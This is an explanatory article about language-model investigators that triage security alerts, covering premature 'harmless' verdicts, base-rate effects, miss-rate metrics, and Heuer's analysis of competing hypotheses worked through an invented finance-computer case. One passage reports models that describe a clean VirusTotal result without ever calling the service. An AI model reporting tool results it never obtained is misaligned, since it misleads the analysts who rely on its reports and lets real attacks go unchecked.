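# Weighing rival explanations in investigations by language models: competing hypotheses, devil's advocates and debate

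## What a language-model investigator decides, and how it can conclude "harmless" too early

A language-model investigator is a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, that uses tools such as log searches to decide what caused a security alert. Security teams have begun to give these systems the first look at alerts, a job that junior staff used to do alone. The error those teams fear most is a verdict of "harmless" on a real attack. Several techniques are meant to prevent this error by making the investigator weigh rival explanations before it settles on one. They include analysis of competing hypotheses (a matrix method from intelligence work), instructions to look for other explanations, a second model that argues against the verdict, and debate between several models.

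### Alerts, logs and first-line triage

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks. It works from logs, which are automatic records of logins, program starts, file accesses and network connections. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects these logs from across the organisation in one place, where analysts can search them. Detection rules run over the same logs, and when a rule matches, it raises an alert, a notice that some recorded activity looks suspicious.

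An alert alone proves very little, because a rule can match exactly the pattern it was written to catch even when the activity is legitimate. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call this a benign trigger in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Backups are a typical source of confusion. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One manager recalled a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look just like data theft, and only someone who knew the company's routines could tell the difference.

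*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, sort new alerts. Tier 2 investigates the serious ones in depth, tier 3 hunts for threats that no rule has caught and handles major incidents, and tier 4 manages the centre. The sorting in tier 1 is called triage. Each alert is either dismissed, which means closed as harmless, or escalated, which means passed to a human analyst for a closer look.

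Work piles up at triage. The vendor Prophet Security surveyed 250 security staff for its report *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), which found that the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day, while the largest organisations raise the mean to nearly 1,000. An average investigation takes about 75 minutes, according to IT-Online's coverage of the same survey, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026). At that pace, investigating each day's 100 alerts would take about fifteen eight-hour working days, which largely explains why respondents left 28% of their alerts uninvestigated.

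### How an investigator reaches a verdict

A language-model investigator does the job of a tier-1 analyst. It reads the alert, chooses a search, reads the result, and then decides whether to search again or stop and give a verdict. In ALERT-BENCH, a test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built by replaying four days of recorded company activity through a working log store, the investigator starts with only one alert. It can fetch other alerts from the same machine or rule, look up an address or user name in the security records, count alerts over a period, or look for spikes and rare combinations. Depending on the design, it may make between three and fifteen tool calls per alert.

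Elastic, a company that sells security software, has published a recorded step from one of its own tests. The task was to check a suspicious file. The model first wrote that it would look up the file's fingerprint on VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines, and then made the call. The result came back with 65 engines reporting the file as malicious and 3 detecting nothing, and the model reported that verdict. (The fingerprint belonged to a harmless test file that antivirus engines flag by design, so the right answer never changed.)

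Models detect attacks mostly because they can search for evidence, at least in the one comparison that isolates its effect. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment with four models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. Given only the alert and a summary of the network logs, none of the models recognised a single malicious case. When the researchers let the same models run database queries, read the results and ask for another round, the average detection rate rose to 93%. However, the test covered only one attack scenario with an artificial alert. GPT-5-mini caught every attack in 100 runs but also marked every harmless case as "uncertain", so in practice an analyst would have to review each of those.

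A model that can search the records may still fail to find the right one. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) gave models a database of 57 log tables, some with more than a hundred columns, and asked questions that required following a trail from one alert to another. A correct answer scored 1 and partial progress scored less. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. The benchmark tests retrieval, and the models did not have to give a verdict, but an investigator that cannot find the key record will have to judge without it.

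Some organisations have a person approve every decision to close an alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests language-model investigators in a simulated company. There, the model receives an alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and returns a verdict and a confidence value. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert.

### How widely security teams use them

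Estimates of AI use in security vary with the question asked. The SANS Institute, a security training body, surveyed 444 practitioners for its 2026 report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 79% of them use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built such tools into a defined workflow. Survey questions about AI investigators come mostly from companies that sell them. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 39% said they use AI for autonomous investigations. Another vendor, Strike48, polled 534 security and IT leaders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 74% had deployed AI agents in their operations centre, up from 36% in May. Only 30% let those agents act with high or full autonomy,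 and 47% have a person carry out or approve each action.

These numbers are uncertain because vendors benefit from showing wide adoption, but they suggest that use is broad and still fairly shallow. Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn*, a Dutch report on a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the vendor Vectra AI, gives a similar picture: 95% used AI agents or assistants to some degree, and AI carried on average 17% of the workload. Surveys by the same three vendors put unread alerts at 28% (Prophet), 55% (Dropzone) and 63% (Vectra). Whichever figure is closest, the realistic alternative to a model's verdict is often that no human looks at the alert, which weakens any comparison with an attentive analyst. In the Prophet survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a material incident.

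Earlier studies of security centres found that false alarms were the main complaint. But when Thurner and colleagues interviewed security staff between January 2025 and April 2026, over-reliance on the model received the highest risk rating in almost every interview, mainly because it lets real attacks through. One chief information security officer said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most interviewees wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people, but several doubted that people would keep checking. One manager described how reviewers, after weeks in which the tool works fine, skip one review, then another, until the model is making the decisions without anyone noticing. The interviewees were a self-selected group reporting their perceptions, and much of what they said about triage concerned systems they imagined rather than ran. Their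 centres used language models mostly for reports and summaries.

### The premature benign conclusion

A premature benign conclusion is a verdict of "harmless" reached before the evidence gathered can justify it. It differs from a missed attack, in which the investigator dismisses a real attack. A premature conclusion may be correct if the activity was innocent, and an investigator can miss an attack even after a thorough search if the intruder's traces look just like routine work. For example, for three of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues found a harmless log line that was identical except for its time stamp and process number.

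An investigator can conclude "harmless" without checking anything. Elastic warns of models that describe a clean VirusTotal result without having called VirusTotal, and the final text reads as well as an honest one. Probably more often, the investigator does search, finds nothing, and treats that as proof that the activity was harmless. But the search may have covered too narrow a time window, or the intruder may have continued under another account. The records may also contain an innocent explanation, sometimes because the attacker put it there.

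The error is easy to make because "harmless" is nearly always right. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, cites a measurement in one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Someone who dismissed all of them unread would be right about 9,999 times in 10,000. Stefan Axelsson formally analyzed this difficulty in intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy. When attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts raises about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

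The same arithmetic makes an investigator that stops early look accurate. Across the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, investigations in which no search returned any record ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 dismissed attacks. An audit of those dismissals would find 82% of them correct, even though attacks made up 18% of the alerts in the test. With attacks as rare as they are in a working centre, an audit would find almost every dismissal correct even if the investigator handled each attack just as badly.

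Something similar happens to people. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews earlier laboratory work in which participants got worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. In another experiment, participants trained on alarms that were real 52% of the time later caught more threats than participants trained on alarms that were real 12% of the time, though both groups took the same test. These results are about human attention and learning, so they do not show that a language model develops the same habit from the alerts it handles.

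A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but a dismissed attack leaves the intruder inside, free to copy data or move to other machines. A closed alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, and then nobody discovers or corrects the mistake. The available tests suggest that the risk is substantial. Each of those five common designs, all running on GPT-4.1, dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts in a single replayed scenario. In Canale's simulated company, language-model triage removed about 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks.

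### Measuring the two errors

A single number rarely describes a triage system fairly, because an investigator that escalates everything misses no attacks and one that dismisses everything raises no false alarms. In an invented day with 1,000 alerts, 10 come from attacks. The investigator escalates 6 of the attack alerts and dismisses 4. It escalates 50 of the 990 harmless alerts and dismisses 940. The last column shows the results of dismissing every alert without investigating.

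| Measure | Calculation | Investigator | Dismiss everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | attack alerts escalated ÷ all attack alerts | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 0% |
| Miss rate | attack alerts dismissed ÷ all attack alerts | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | harmless alerts escalated ÷ all harmless alerts | 50 ÷ 990 = 5.1% | 0% |
| Precision | attack alerts escalated ÷ all alerts escalated | 6 ÷ 56 = 10.7% | undefined |
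| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.18 | 0 |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all alerts | 946 ÷ 1,000 = 94.6% | 99.0% |

Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is higher for the useless policy than for the useful one. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high. It weights the two equally, but few security teams would consider them equally important, so *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for incident-response agents, uses a variant that gives more weight to catching attacks. For a rough comparison with humans, it reports that tier-2 analysts detect about 85–90% of real incidents and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. In the table's terms, that is a miss rate of 10–15% and a false-alarm rate of 20–30%.

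Precision and F1 are hard to compare across settings because they depend on how common attacks are. The investigator in the table has a precision of 10.7%. With the same miss and false-alarm rates, its precision would be about 72% on the ALERT-BENCH mix of 225 attack alerts and 1,022 harmless ones, and about 0.1% where one alert in 10,000 is real. The miss rate has no such built-in dependence, so it is better for comparing tests, as long as the unit (alerts or attacks) is the same. One attack often sets off several alerts, and an investigator can dismiss some of them while an analyst still finds the attack through another. Canale therefore counts closed attack alerts separately from lost attacks, which are those left with no alert.

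### The case of the finance computer

An invented incident shows how the different methods work. At 02:13 an administrator account runs a script on a computer in the finance department. The script downloads a file from an internet address the company has never contacted. A change ticket, the form in which IT staff record planned work, lists that computer and that night. The investigator searches the log store for later logins by the same account, and the search returns nothing.

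There are three candidate explanations:

- H1: the script is approved maintenance.
- H2: an intruder is using a stolen administrator account.
- H3: a scheduled script is faulty and has done something nobody intended.

H1 and H3 would justify dismissing the alert, although under H3 somebody still has to repair the script. H2 calls for escalation.

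## Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

The change ticket in the finance case offers a ready explanation, and someone with a hundred alerts in the queue would probably accept it and move on. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for comparing such an explanation with its rivals before accepting it. Richards Heuer, who spent 28 years at the CIA, developed it for intelligence analysts. The standard description is the eighth chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book based on articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. The chapter divides the procedure into eight steps, built around a table that compares every piece of evidence with every explanation.

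### The habit behind the method

According to the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, ACH grew out of a dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States. Some CIA officers believed the KGB had sent him to deceive them, while others thought his defection was genuine. Heuer first found the written case against Nosenko persuasive, and later found the case for him more so. He wondered how two opposite arguments could both look so convincing, and decided that each side had picked evidence to suit its conclusion, as lawyers do. In the same obituary, James Bruce, who helped Heuer teach the method in a course on deception, recalls one success. A former student soon used ACH to show that Libya had tricked American analysts into believing that an accidental fire at the Rabta chemical weapons plant had cost it a weapons capability.

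In an earlier chapter of the book, which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published, Heuer says he thinks most analysts pick the first explanation that seems good enough, a strategy called satisficing, and then check whether the information fits it. They mostly notice information that bears on their favourite. They may never consider the right explanation, because people are poor at thinking of every possibility. The supporting evidence also looks stronger than it is, since most of it would fit the rival explanations just as well. When the psychologist P. C. Wason asked people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 (any three ascending numbers), they mostly tried sequences that fitted their own guess, and only 6 of 29 were right the first time they thought they had found the rule.

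A security investigator would make the same mistake if it assumed the finance alert came from maintenance, confirmed the ticket and the administrator's name, and stopped there.

### The eight steps

Step 1 is to list possible answers to a question, here what caused the alert at 02:13. Heuer recommends that a group of people with different backgrounds list all their ideas before judging any of them. He sets no correct number of hypotheses, but he suggests listing more when the uncertainty or the stakes are high, and grouping them once there are more than seven. He says analysts should remove a hypothesis only when positive evidence shows that it is wrong. A lack of evidence for it is not enough, because a competent deceiver, for example, leaves little to find. For the finance computer, the hypotheses are maintenance (H1), an intruder (H2) and a faulty script (H3).

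In step 2, the analyst lists the evidence by asking what they should expect to see, or not to see, if each hypothesis were true. The list also includes assumptions, which often drive the judgment, and missing evidence. If an army has not taken the steps it would need to take before an attack, that may matter more than the steps it has taken. Different hypotheses tend to suggest different searches. To test H3, the investigator would check earlier runs of the script, where a fault would probably have shown up. For H2, it would look for new accounts and for connections from the finance computer to other machines. To keep the example small, the evidence here consists of four items: the script run, the change ticket, the new internet address, and the search for later logins that returned nothing.

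In step 3 the analyst combines the two lists into a matrix, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They then work row by row, judging whether each item of evidence is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. Heuer considers this the most important step and the one people are most likely to get wrong, because they normally take one hypothesis and go through the evidence for it.

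| Evidence | H1: approved maintenance | H2: intruder | H3: faulty script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator account ran a script | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Ticket lists this computer and night | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Download from a new address | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| No later logins found | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistencies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
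| Inconsistencies without the ticket | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ticket counts against H2 and H3 because it would be a coincidence if an intrusion or a fault fell on the same computer and night that IT staff had scheduled for work. The new address counts against H1 and H3 because planned jobs and scheduled scripts usually download from the same few servers.

A row helps most when its evidence is diagnostic, meaning much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer illustrates this with a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever. In the finance matrix, the script run raised the alert, but it isn't diagnostic because it fits all three explanations. Heuer's example matrix, which uses invented evidence, is about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993.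 Saddam Hussein's public statement has no diagnostic value there, because he might say one thing and do another. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do have diagnostic value, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

The empty finance search is consistent with an intruder (H2) as well, because it covered only one account and an intruder who had switched accounts or had not yet returned would also leave it empty. Heuer advises anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask, "If this hypothesis is true, can I realistically expect to see evidence of it?" He discusses a similar case from 1998, when American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then did. He argues that ACH would have made analysts take Indian concealment more seriously, which is plausible, but he wrote this after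 the tests and nobody can check it.

Step 4 refines the matrix. The analyst moves rows that do not distinguish between the hypotheses to another list, as a record that somebody considered them. The hypotheses may also need rewording or splitting, and two that no evidence can distinguish may need merging. Here the analyst removes the script run and the empty search, which leaves the ticket and the address.

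In step 5, the analyst reads down the columns and tries to reject each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies leads, however much evidence agrees with the others. Heuer reasons that anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas one item that clearly contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. He notes in an earlier chapter that intelligence evidence rarely rules out anything completely, so in practice rejecting a hypothesis means judging it unlikely. For the finance computer, H1 and H2 tie with one inconsistency each, and H3 trails with two. Heuer treats such a count as a rough ranking only, because some evidence matters more than other evidence. Analysts who disagree with the result should look for the factor they left out of the matrix, and they make the final decision themselves.

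Step 6 tests how far the conclusion depends on a few items. If the ticket is wrong or misleading, H2 has no inconsistencies left and leads. If the address is harmless, for example because a supplier has moved its downloads to a new server, H1 leads. The output is a short list of things to recheck, with the ticket at the top because an intruder with an administrator's account might have written it. The investigator can look up who opened the ticket and when, and a human analyst can ask that person.

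In step 7 the analyst reports how likely each hypothesis is, not just the leading one. Heuer points out that "probably true" can mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance, and that whoever acts on the report may need a plan in case the conclusion is wrong. A triage system that returns only "dismiss" or "escalate" loses this information. Attaching the matrix would preserve it and show the human analyst that the verdict depends on one ticket.

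In step 8, the investigator lists future events that would show the conclusion was wrong. Writing the list in advance makes those events harder to explain away if they happen. An investigator who dismisses a finance alert, for example, could record that it should be reopened if any company computer contacts the same address again, or if the administrator account logs in while its owner is on holiday.

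### The same case with probabilities

Heuer also allows a more exact version, in which the analyst replaces each mark with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. People at the CIA already knew the mathematics for combining such probabilities. In June 1970, CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* described tests of a method in which analysts judged one piece of evidence at a time and a computer combined their judgments.

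The method works with odds, which compare the probabilities of two hypotheses. If H1 has a probability of 90% and H2 has 2%, the odds of H2 against H1 are 2 to 90, or 1 to 45. The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic an item is. It equals the probability of seeing the item if H2 is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H1 is true. Zlotnick's example is a report of foreign troops moving to a border. If the report is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the item does not help to choose between the hypotheses. Bayes' theorem then gives the updated odds:

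posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of item 1 × likelihood ratio of item 2 × …

The prior odds describe how the hypotheses compare before the analyst considers any of the listed evidence. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items of evidence are independent of one another once a hypothesis is assumed true. With three hypotheses, the analyst multiplies each prior by all the likelihoods for that hypothesis, then divides each result by the sum of the three so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

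The numbers in the next table are illustrative, including the assumptions that 80% of approved jobs of this kind have a matching ticket and that 10% of intrusions coincide with one.

| | H1: maintenance | H2: intruder | H3: faulty script | H2 compared with H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 to 45 |
| Script run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | × 1 |
| Ticket | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | × 1/8 |
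| New address | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | × 12 |
| No later logins found | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | × 2/3 |
| Posterior probability | 96.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1 to 45 |
| Posterior probability without the ticket | 78.9% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 8 to 45 |

For H2 the product is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.00036. For H1 it is 0.0162 and for H3 it is 0.00018. The three add up to 0.01674, and H2 makes up 2.2% of that.

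The last column shows why the intruder's probability hardly moves from its starting point of 2%. The new address multiplies the odds of an intruder relative to maintenance by 12, the ticket divides them by 8, and the empty search cuts them by a third. These changes cancel out (12 × 1/8 × 2/3 = 1). Without the ticket, the other two would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the intruder's probability to 14%.

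Whether to escalate depends on both the probability of an intruder and how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, the investigator should escalate once that probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. At that threshold, the decision depends on the ticket. If a missed attack is a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the investigator should escalate with or without the ticket, even though maintenance is by far the best explanation either way.

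### Where the count goes wrong, and what can repair it

The matrix and the probabilities rank the hypotheses differently. With the ticket, maintenance and the intruder are level in the matrix, but the calculation gives maintenance 97% and the intruder 2%. Without it, the intruder leads the matrix, but maintenance is still more than five times as likely. The main cause is the prior. If all three hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the same likelihoods would give maintenance and the intruder 47% each and H3 6%. Without the ticket, the intruder would lead with 80%. Both rankings match the matrix. So in this example, counting inconsistencies gives the right order only if intrusions are as common as maintenance.

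Heuer's procedure leaves room for base rates, since assumptions count as evidence in step 2. The analyst could add a row for "alerts like this nearly always come from routine work" and mark it inconsistent with H2 and H3. H1 would then lead with one inconsistency against two for H2. But the new row counts as only one mark against H2, the same as the ticket, although the prior odds are 45 to 1 and the ticket's ratio is only 8 to 1. Without the ticket, H1 and H2 are tied again.

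Using base rates has its own risk in security work. If the investigator started from a prior of 0.01%, the share of real attacks in one large operation, the probability of an intruder in the finance case would stay below 0.1% even without the ticket. An investigator that used this prior for every alert would dismiss almost all of them, and its calculations would appear to justify doing so. A better prior is the share of real attacks among past alerts from the same rule on similar computers. Many teams won't know that number, partly because they closed some alerts without investigating them.

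A plain count also treats every inconsistency as equally strong. Suppose the company's maintenance jobs almost never use a new address, so the likelihood of seeing one under H1 and H3 is 0.005 instead of 0.05. Every mark in the matrix stays the same, but the probability of an intruder rises from 2.2% to 18%, with the ticket still included in the evidence.

The usual reply is to weight the evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes how analysts do this with software from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). The analyst rates each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low, and rates its fit with each hypothesis on a scale that runs down to "very inconsistent". The program converts the ratings into numbers and calculates an inconsistency score for each hypothesis. *A comprehensive model and computational methods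 to improve Situation Awareness* recommends extending such techniques in some situations with explicit rules for weighting evidence or with probability theory.

The quality of a weighted score depends on where its weights come from. Bayes' theorem gives one set, because taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition. In base 2, the ticket contributes 3 points against the intruder relative to maintenance, the address 3.6 points in favour, the empty search 0.6 against, and the prior odds 5.5 against. Adding these up gives the same answer as the odds calculation. The plain count is a crude version of this sum, in which the ticket and the address count for one point each and everything else counts for nothing. Weights that an analyst picks by feel lie somewhere between the two, and it is hard to know whether they are better than equal weights without likelihoods to compare them with.

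Karvetski and Mandel also object that ACH never defines "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third may judge how well the two seem to match. In the finance example, the probability of a new address if there is an intruder is 60%, but the probability of an intruder, given only the new address and the priors, is about 20%. The second number already includes the prior, so an analyst who marks every row that way counts the prior again each time. Analysts can avoid the ambiguity by asking in every cell how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, but Heuer suggests that question only as an optional refinement.

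The matrix contains no probabilities, so an analyst who uses it can end up with probabilities that don't add up to 100%, such as 80% for maintenance and 50% for an intruder. Dividing each one by the sum, as in the calculation above, corrects this error.

#### Items that depend on one another

Suppose the company's ticket system automatically copies every ticket into a shared calendar, and the investigator finds the calendar entry too. If it adds a row for the entry, H2 has two inconsistencies and H1 has one, so maintenance now leads, even though the entry adds no information beyond the ticket. If the investigator instead lists the new internet address and the new domain name that leads to it as separate items, H1 has two inconsistencies and the intruder leads. Heuer gives no rule for dividing evidence into rows, and in one experiment that Karvetski and Mandel cite, people using ACH tended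 to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent.

Switching to probabilities does not by itself prevent double counting. An investigator that multiplies by the ticket's ratio of 1/8 again for the calendar entry will cut the intruder's probability from 2.2% to 0.3%. The correct calculation uses the probability of the calendar entry given both the hypothesis *and* the ticket. That probability is 100% under every hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and the entry changes nothing. Zlotnick warned that this is harder than it looks, because two items can be independent under one hypothesis and dependent under another.

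#### The choice of hypotheses

The result also depends on which hypotheses are on the list. If nobody lists the intruder, H1 leads with one inconsistency against two for H3, and the calculation gives maintenance a probability of 98.9%. Both methods can only compare the explanations they are given. To address this, Heuer recommends using a varied group in step 1 and keeping unproven hypotheses under consideration. An analyst can also add "something else" as a hypothesis, but then has to estimate how likely a new address would be if the cause were something nobody has thought of.

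The matrix and the probability calculation differ more when a hypothesis is split. The investigator could divide H1 into ordinary maintenance and maintenance in which a supplier has just moved its downloads to a new server. The second version is consistent with both the ticket and the address, so it has no inconsistencies and leads the matrix outright. In the calculation, the total probability of maintenance stays at 96.8%. If 5% of maintenance jobs involve such a move, the second version has a prior of 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the new address is certain under it. Ordinary maintenance keeps the remaining 0.855, but the address is impossible under it. Maintenance therefore contributes 0.045 × 1, the same as the 0.90 × 0.05 before the split.

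This matters in triage because "harmless" covers many different explanations. Zlotnick saw a similar problem in warnings of war. When a large country moves troops to a small neighbour's border, the movement looks like strong evidence of an invasion if the alternative is simply "no invasion". After weeks of threats and military alerts, however, an analyst may have narrowed that alternative to "heavy pressure that stops short of invasion". Troops would move under that hypothesis too, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the warning has no effect. A language-model investigator could likewise find a new innocent explanation for each suspicious record. Doing so improves the innocent hypothesis's score in the matrix, but in the calculation each narrower explanation starts from a smaller prior.

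Zlotnick noticed a related problem with unreliable reports. In 1962, analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never put missiles in Cuba tended to disbelieve refugees who claimed to have seen them. The analysts' opinion of the hypothesis had affected how they rated the evidence meant to test it. In the same way, an investigator already leaning towards maintenance could accept the ticket without checking it. Heuer suggests adding a scale to the matrix for how easily someone could fake each item, which at least makes the analyst consider that question before reading the result.

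#### Doubt that comes from the exercise itself

Heuer reports that analysts who use ACH commonly end up less sure of their first answer and give the alternatives more weight. He thinks this reflects the uncertainty of the situation more accurately. But he also notes, in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, that working out a scenario in detail makes it easier to imagine and so makes it seem more probable. Some of the extra doubt may therefore come from time spent on the alternatives rather than from evidence for them. In security triage, this bias would push analysts towards escalation.

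#### Where the numbers come from

Most of the fixes so far replace marks with probabilities, which someone has to supply. Critics told Zlotnick that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Defenders replied that analysts disagree just as much in words, only less visibly. They also had evidence for leaving the final calculation to a machine. In a test reported in *Theorem for Prediction*, a CIA paper, participants typically put the odds of war at 2 to 1, although their own likelihood ratios implied 19 to 1.

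Practical trials were less encouraging. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes CIA projects that used the method and lists many limitations. It reports that the Middle East study, the most complex of the three, was less satisfying and less impressive than the other two. Later researchers have tried to handle complicated cases by drawing the links between items explicitly. *Individuals vs. BARD* presents a system in which a group builds a causal Bayesian network, a map of which things influence which others and how strongly. In such a network the finance ticket would have an arrow to the calendar entry, so nobody could count the two as independent by accident. The group still has to estimate the strength of every arrow.

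A security team has an advantage over the CIA here because it can count some of these numbers. Its logs and tickets should show how often maintenance jobs had a matching ticket last year, and how often they contacted a new address. The intruder's column is much harder to fill in, since most organisations have seen few real attacks of any one kind, but the team can at least try a range of values to see whether its guess matters. If the probability of a new address under H2 is between 0.3 and 0.9, the intruder's probability without the ticket is between about 8% and 20%. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the investigator should dismiss at the bottom of that range and escalate over most of the rest.

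## What tests on people found

Heuer based his case for ACH on his own experience and on psychology experiments with other tasks, such as Wason's number rule. Only a few researchers have since tested the procedure itself. Some checked whether trained people follow it, some whether it makes them less attached to their first explanation, and some whether it makes their answers more accurate. A good result on one of these tests is only weak evidence of a good result on the others.

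### Whether people follow the steps

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts on a training course. They had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day ACH lesson and then had to use its eight steps. The others could work however they liked and had the lesson afterwards. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analyses the probabilities that the analysts gave, and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines their written working.

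The analysts had to judge how likely it was that a captured man belonged to each of four tribes in an invented region. The tribes were the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts received 12 facts about the man, such as that he was under 40 and had a job, along with the share of each tribe that each fact applied to. They could assume everything he had said was true. Bayes' theorem, with the facts treated as independent, gives 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

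Dhami and colleagues (2019) found that all 25 analysts in the ACH group drew the matrix, and 20 took some account of how diagnostic each fact was. But only five ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, which is Heuer's fifth step, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Only one of the 25 applied the scoring scale consistently, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Nine of the 25 gave a final answer that didn't match their own revised matrix. All 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning was clear enough to check reached conclusions that followed from it.

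Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 report that army intelligence officers also resisted ACH, even after training and repeated instructions to use it. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Maegherman and colleagues taught ACH to law students in 2020, only about a third said they had used the matrix. The British Ministry of Defence's handbook has analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, instead of counting inconsistencies as ACH does.

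Some of these departures are probably improvements. Step 5 counts only the inconsistencies, which discards information that Bayes' theorem would use, so the 19 analysts who also counted consistent evidence had a reasonable case for doing so. The inconsistent scoring is harder to defend. The experiments test ACH as people use it after brief training, so a poor result may come from the method, the teaching or both.

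### Whether it reduces bias

Heuer wanted to correct what psychologists call confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for one's first explanation. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested whether ACH reduces this bias. They used a real case with no settled answer, the April 1989 gun turret explosion that killed sailors on the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy considered three causes: a crew member had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published the journal version under the same title.

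The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had been intelligence analysts, typically for about a decade. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three causes. The ACH group filled in a matrix as they read, while the other group filled one in only at the end. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favoured ramming and sabotage but, by their own ratings, the full set favoured friction.

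A participant who weighed everything fairly should have moved towards friction. The average for friction rose from 23 points to 32 in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other group. This apparent benefit could easily be chance because individual answers varied so much, and ramming still led in both groups at the end.

Cheikes and colleagues also measured how strongly people's belief in a cause predicted how favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it. Among people without analyst experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, a statistically significant drop. Among former analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, which is no real difference. This suggests that ACH helps most where the bias is strongest, but the subgroups had only five or seven members each, so the result for people without analyst experience needs repeating before anyone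 relies on it.

The bias in the experiment came from participants giving more weight to items that supported the cause they already preferred. When an item clearly favoured or contradicted a cause, they read it the wrong way round in only 14 of 984 ratings. In the finance case, a biased investigator would probably admit that the new internet address counts against maintenance but treat it as a minor detail.

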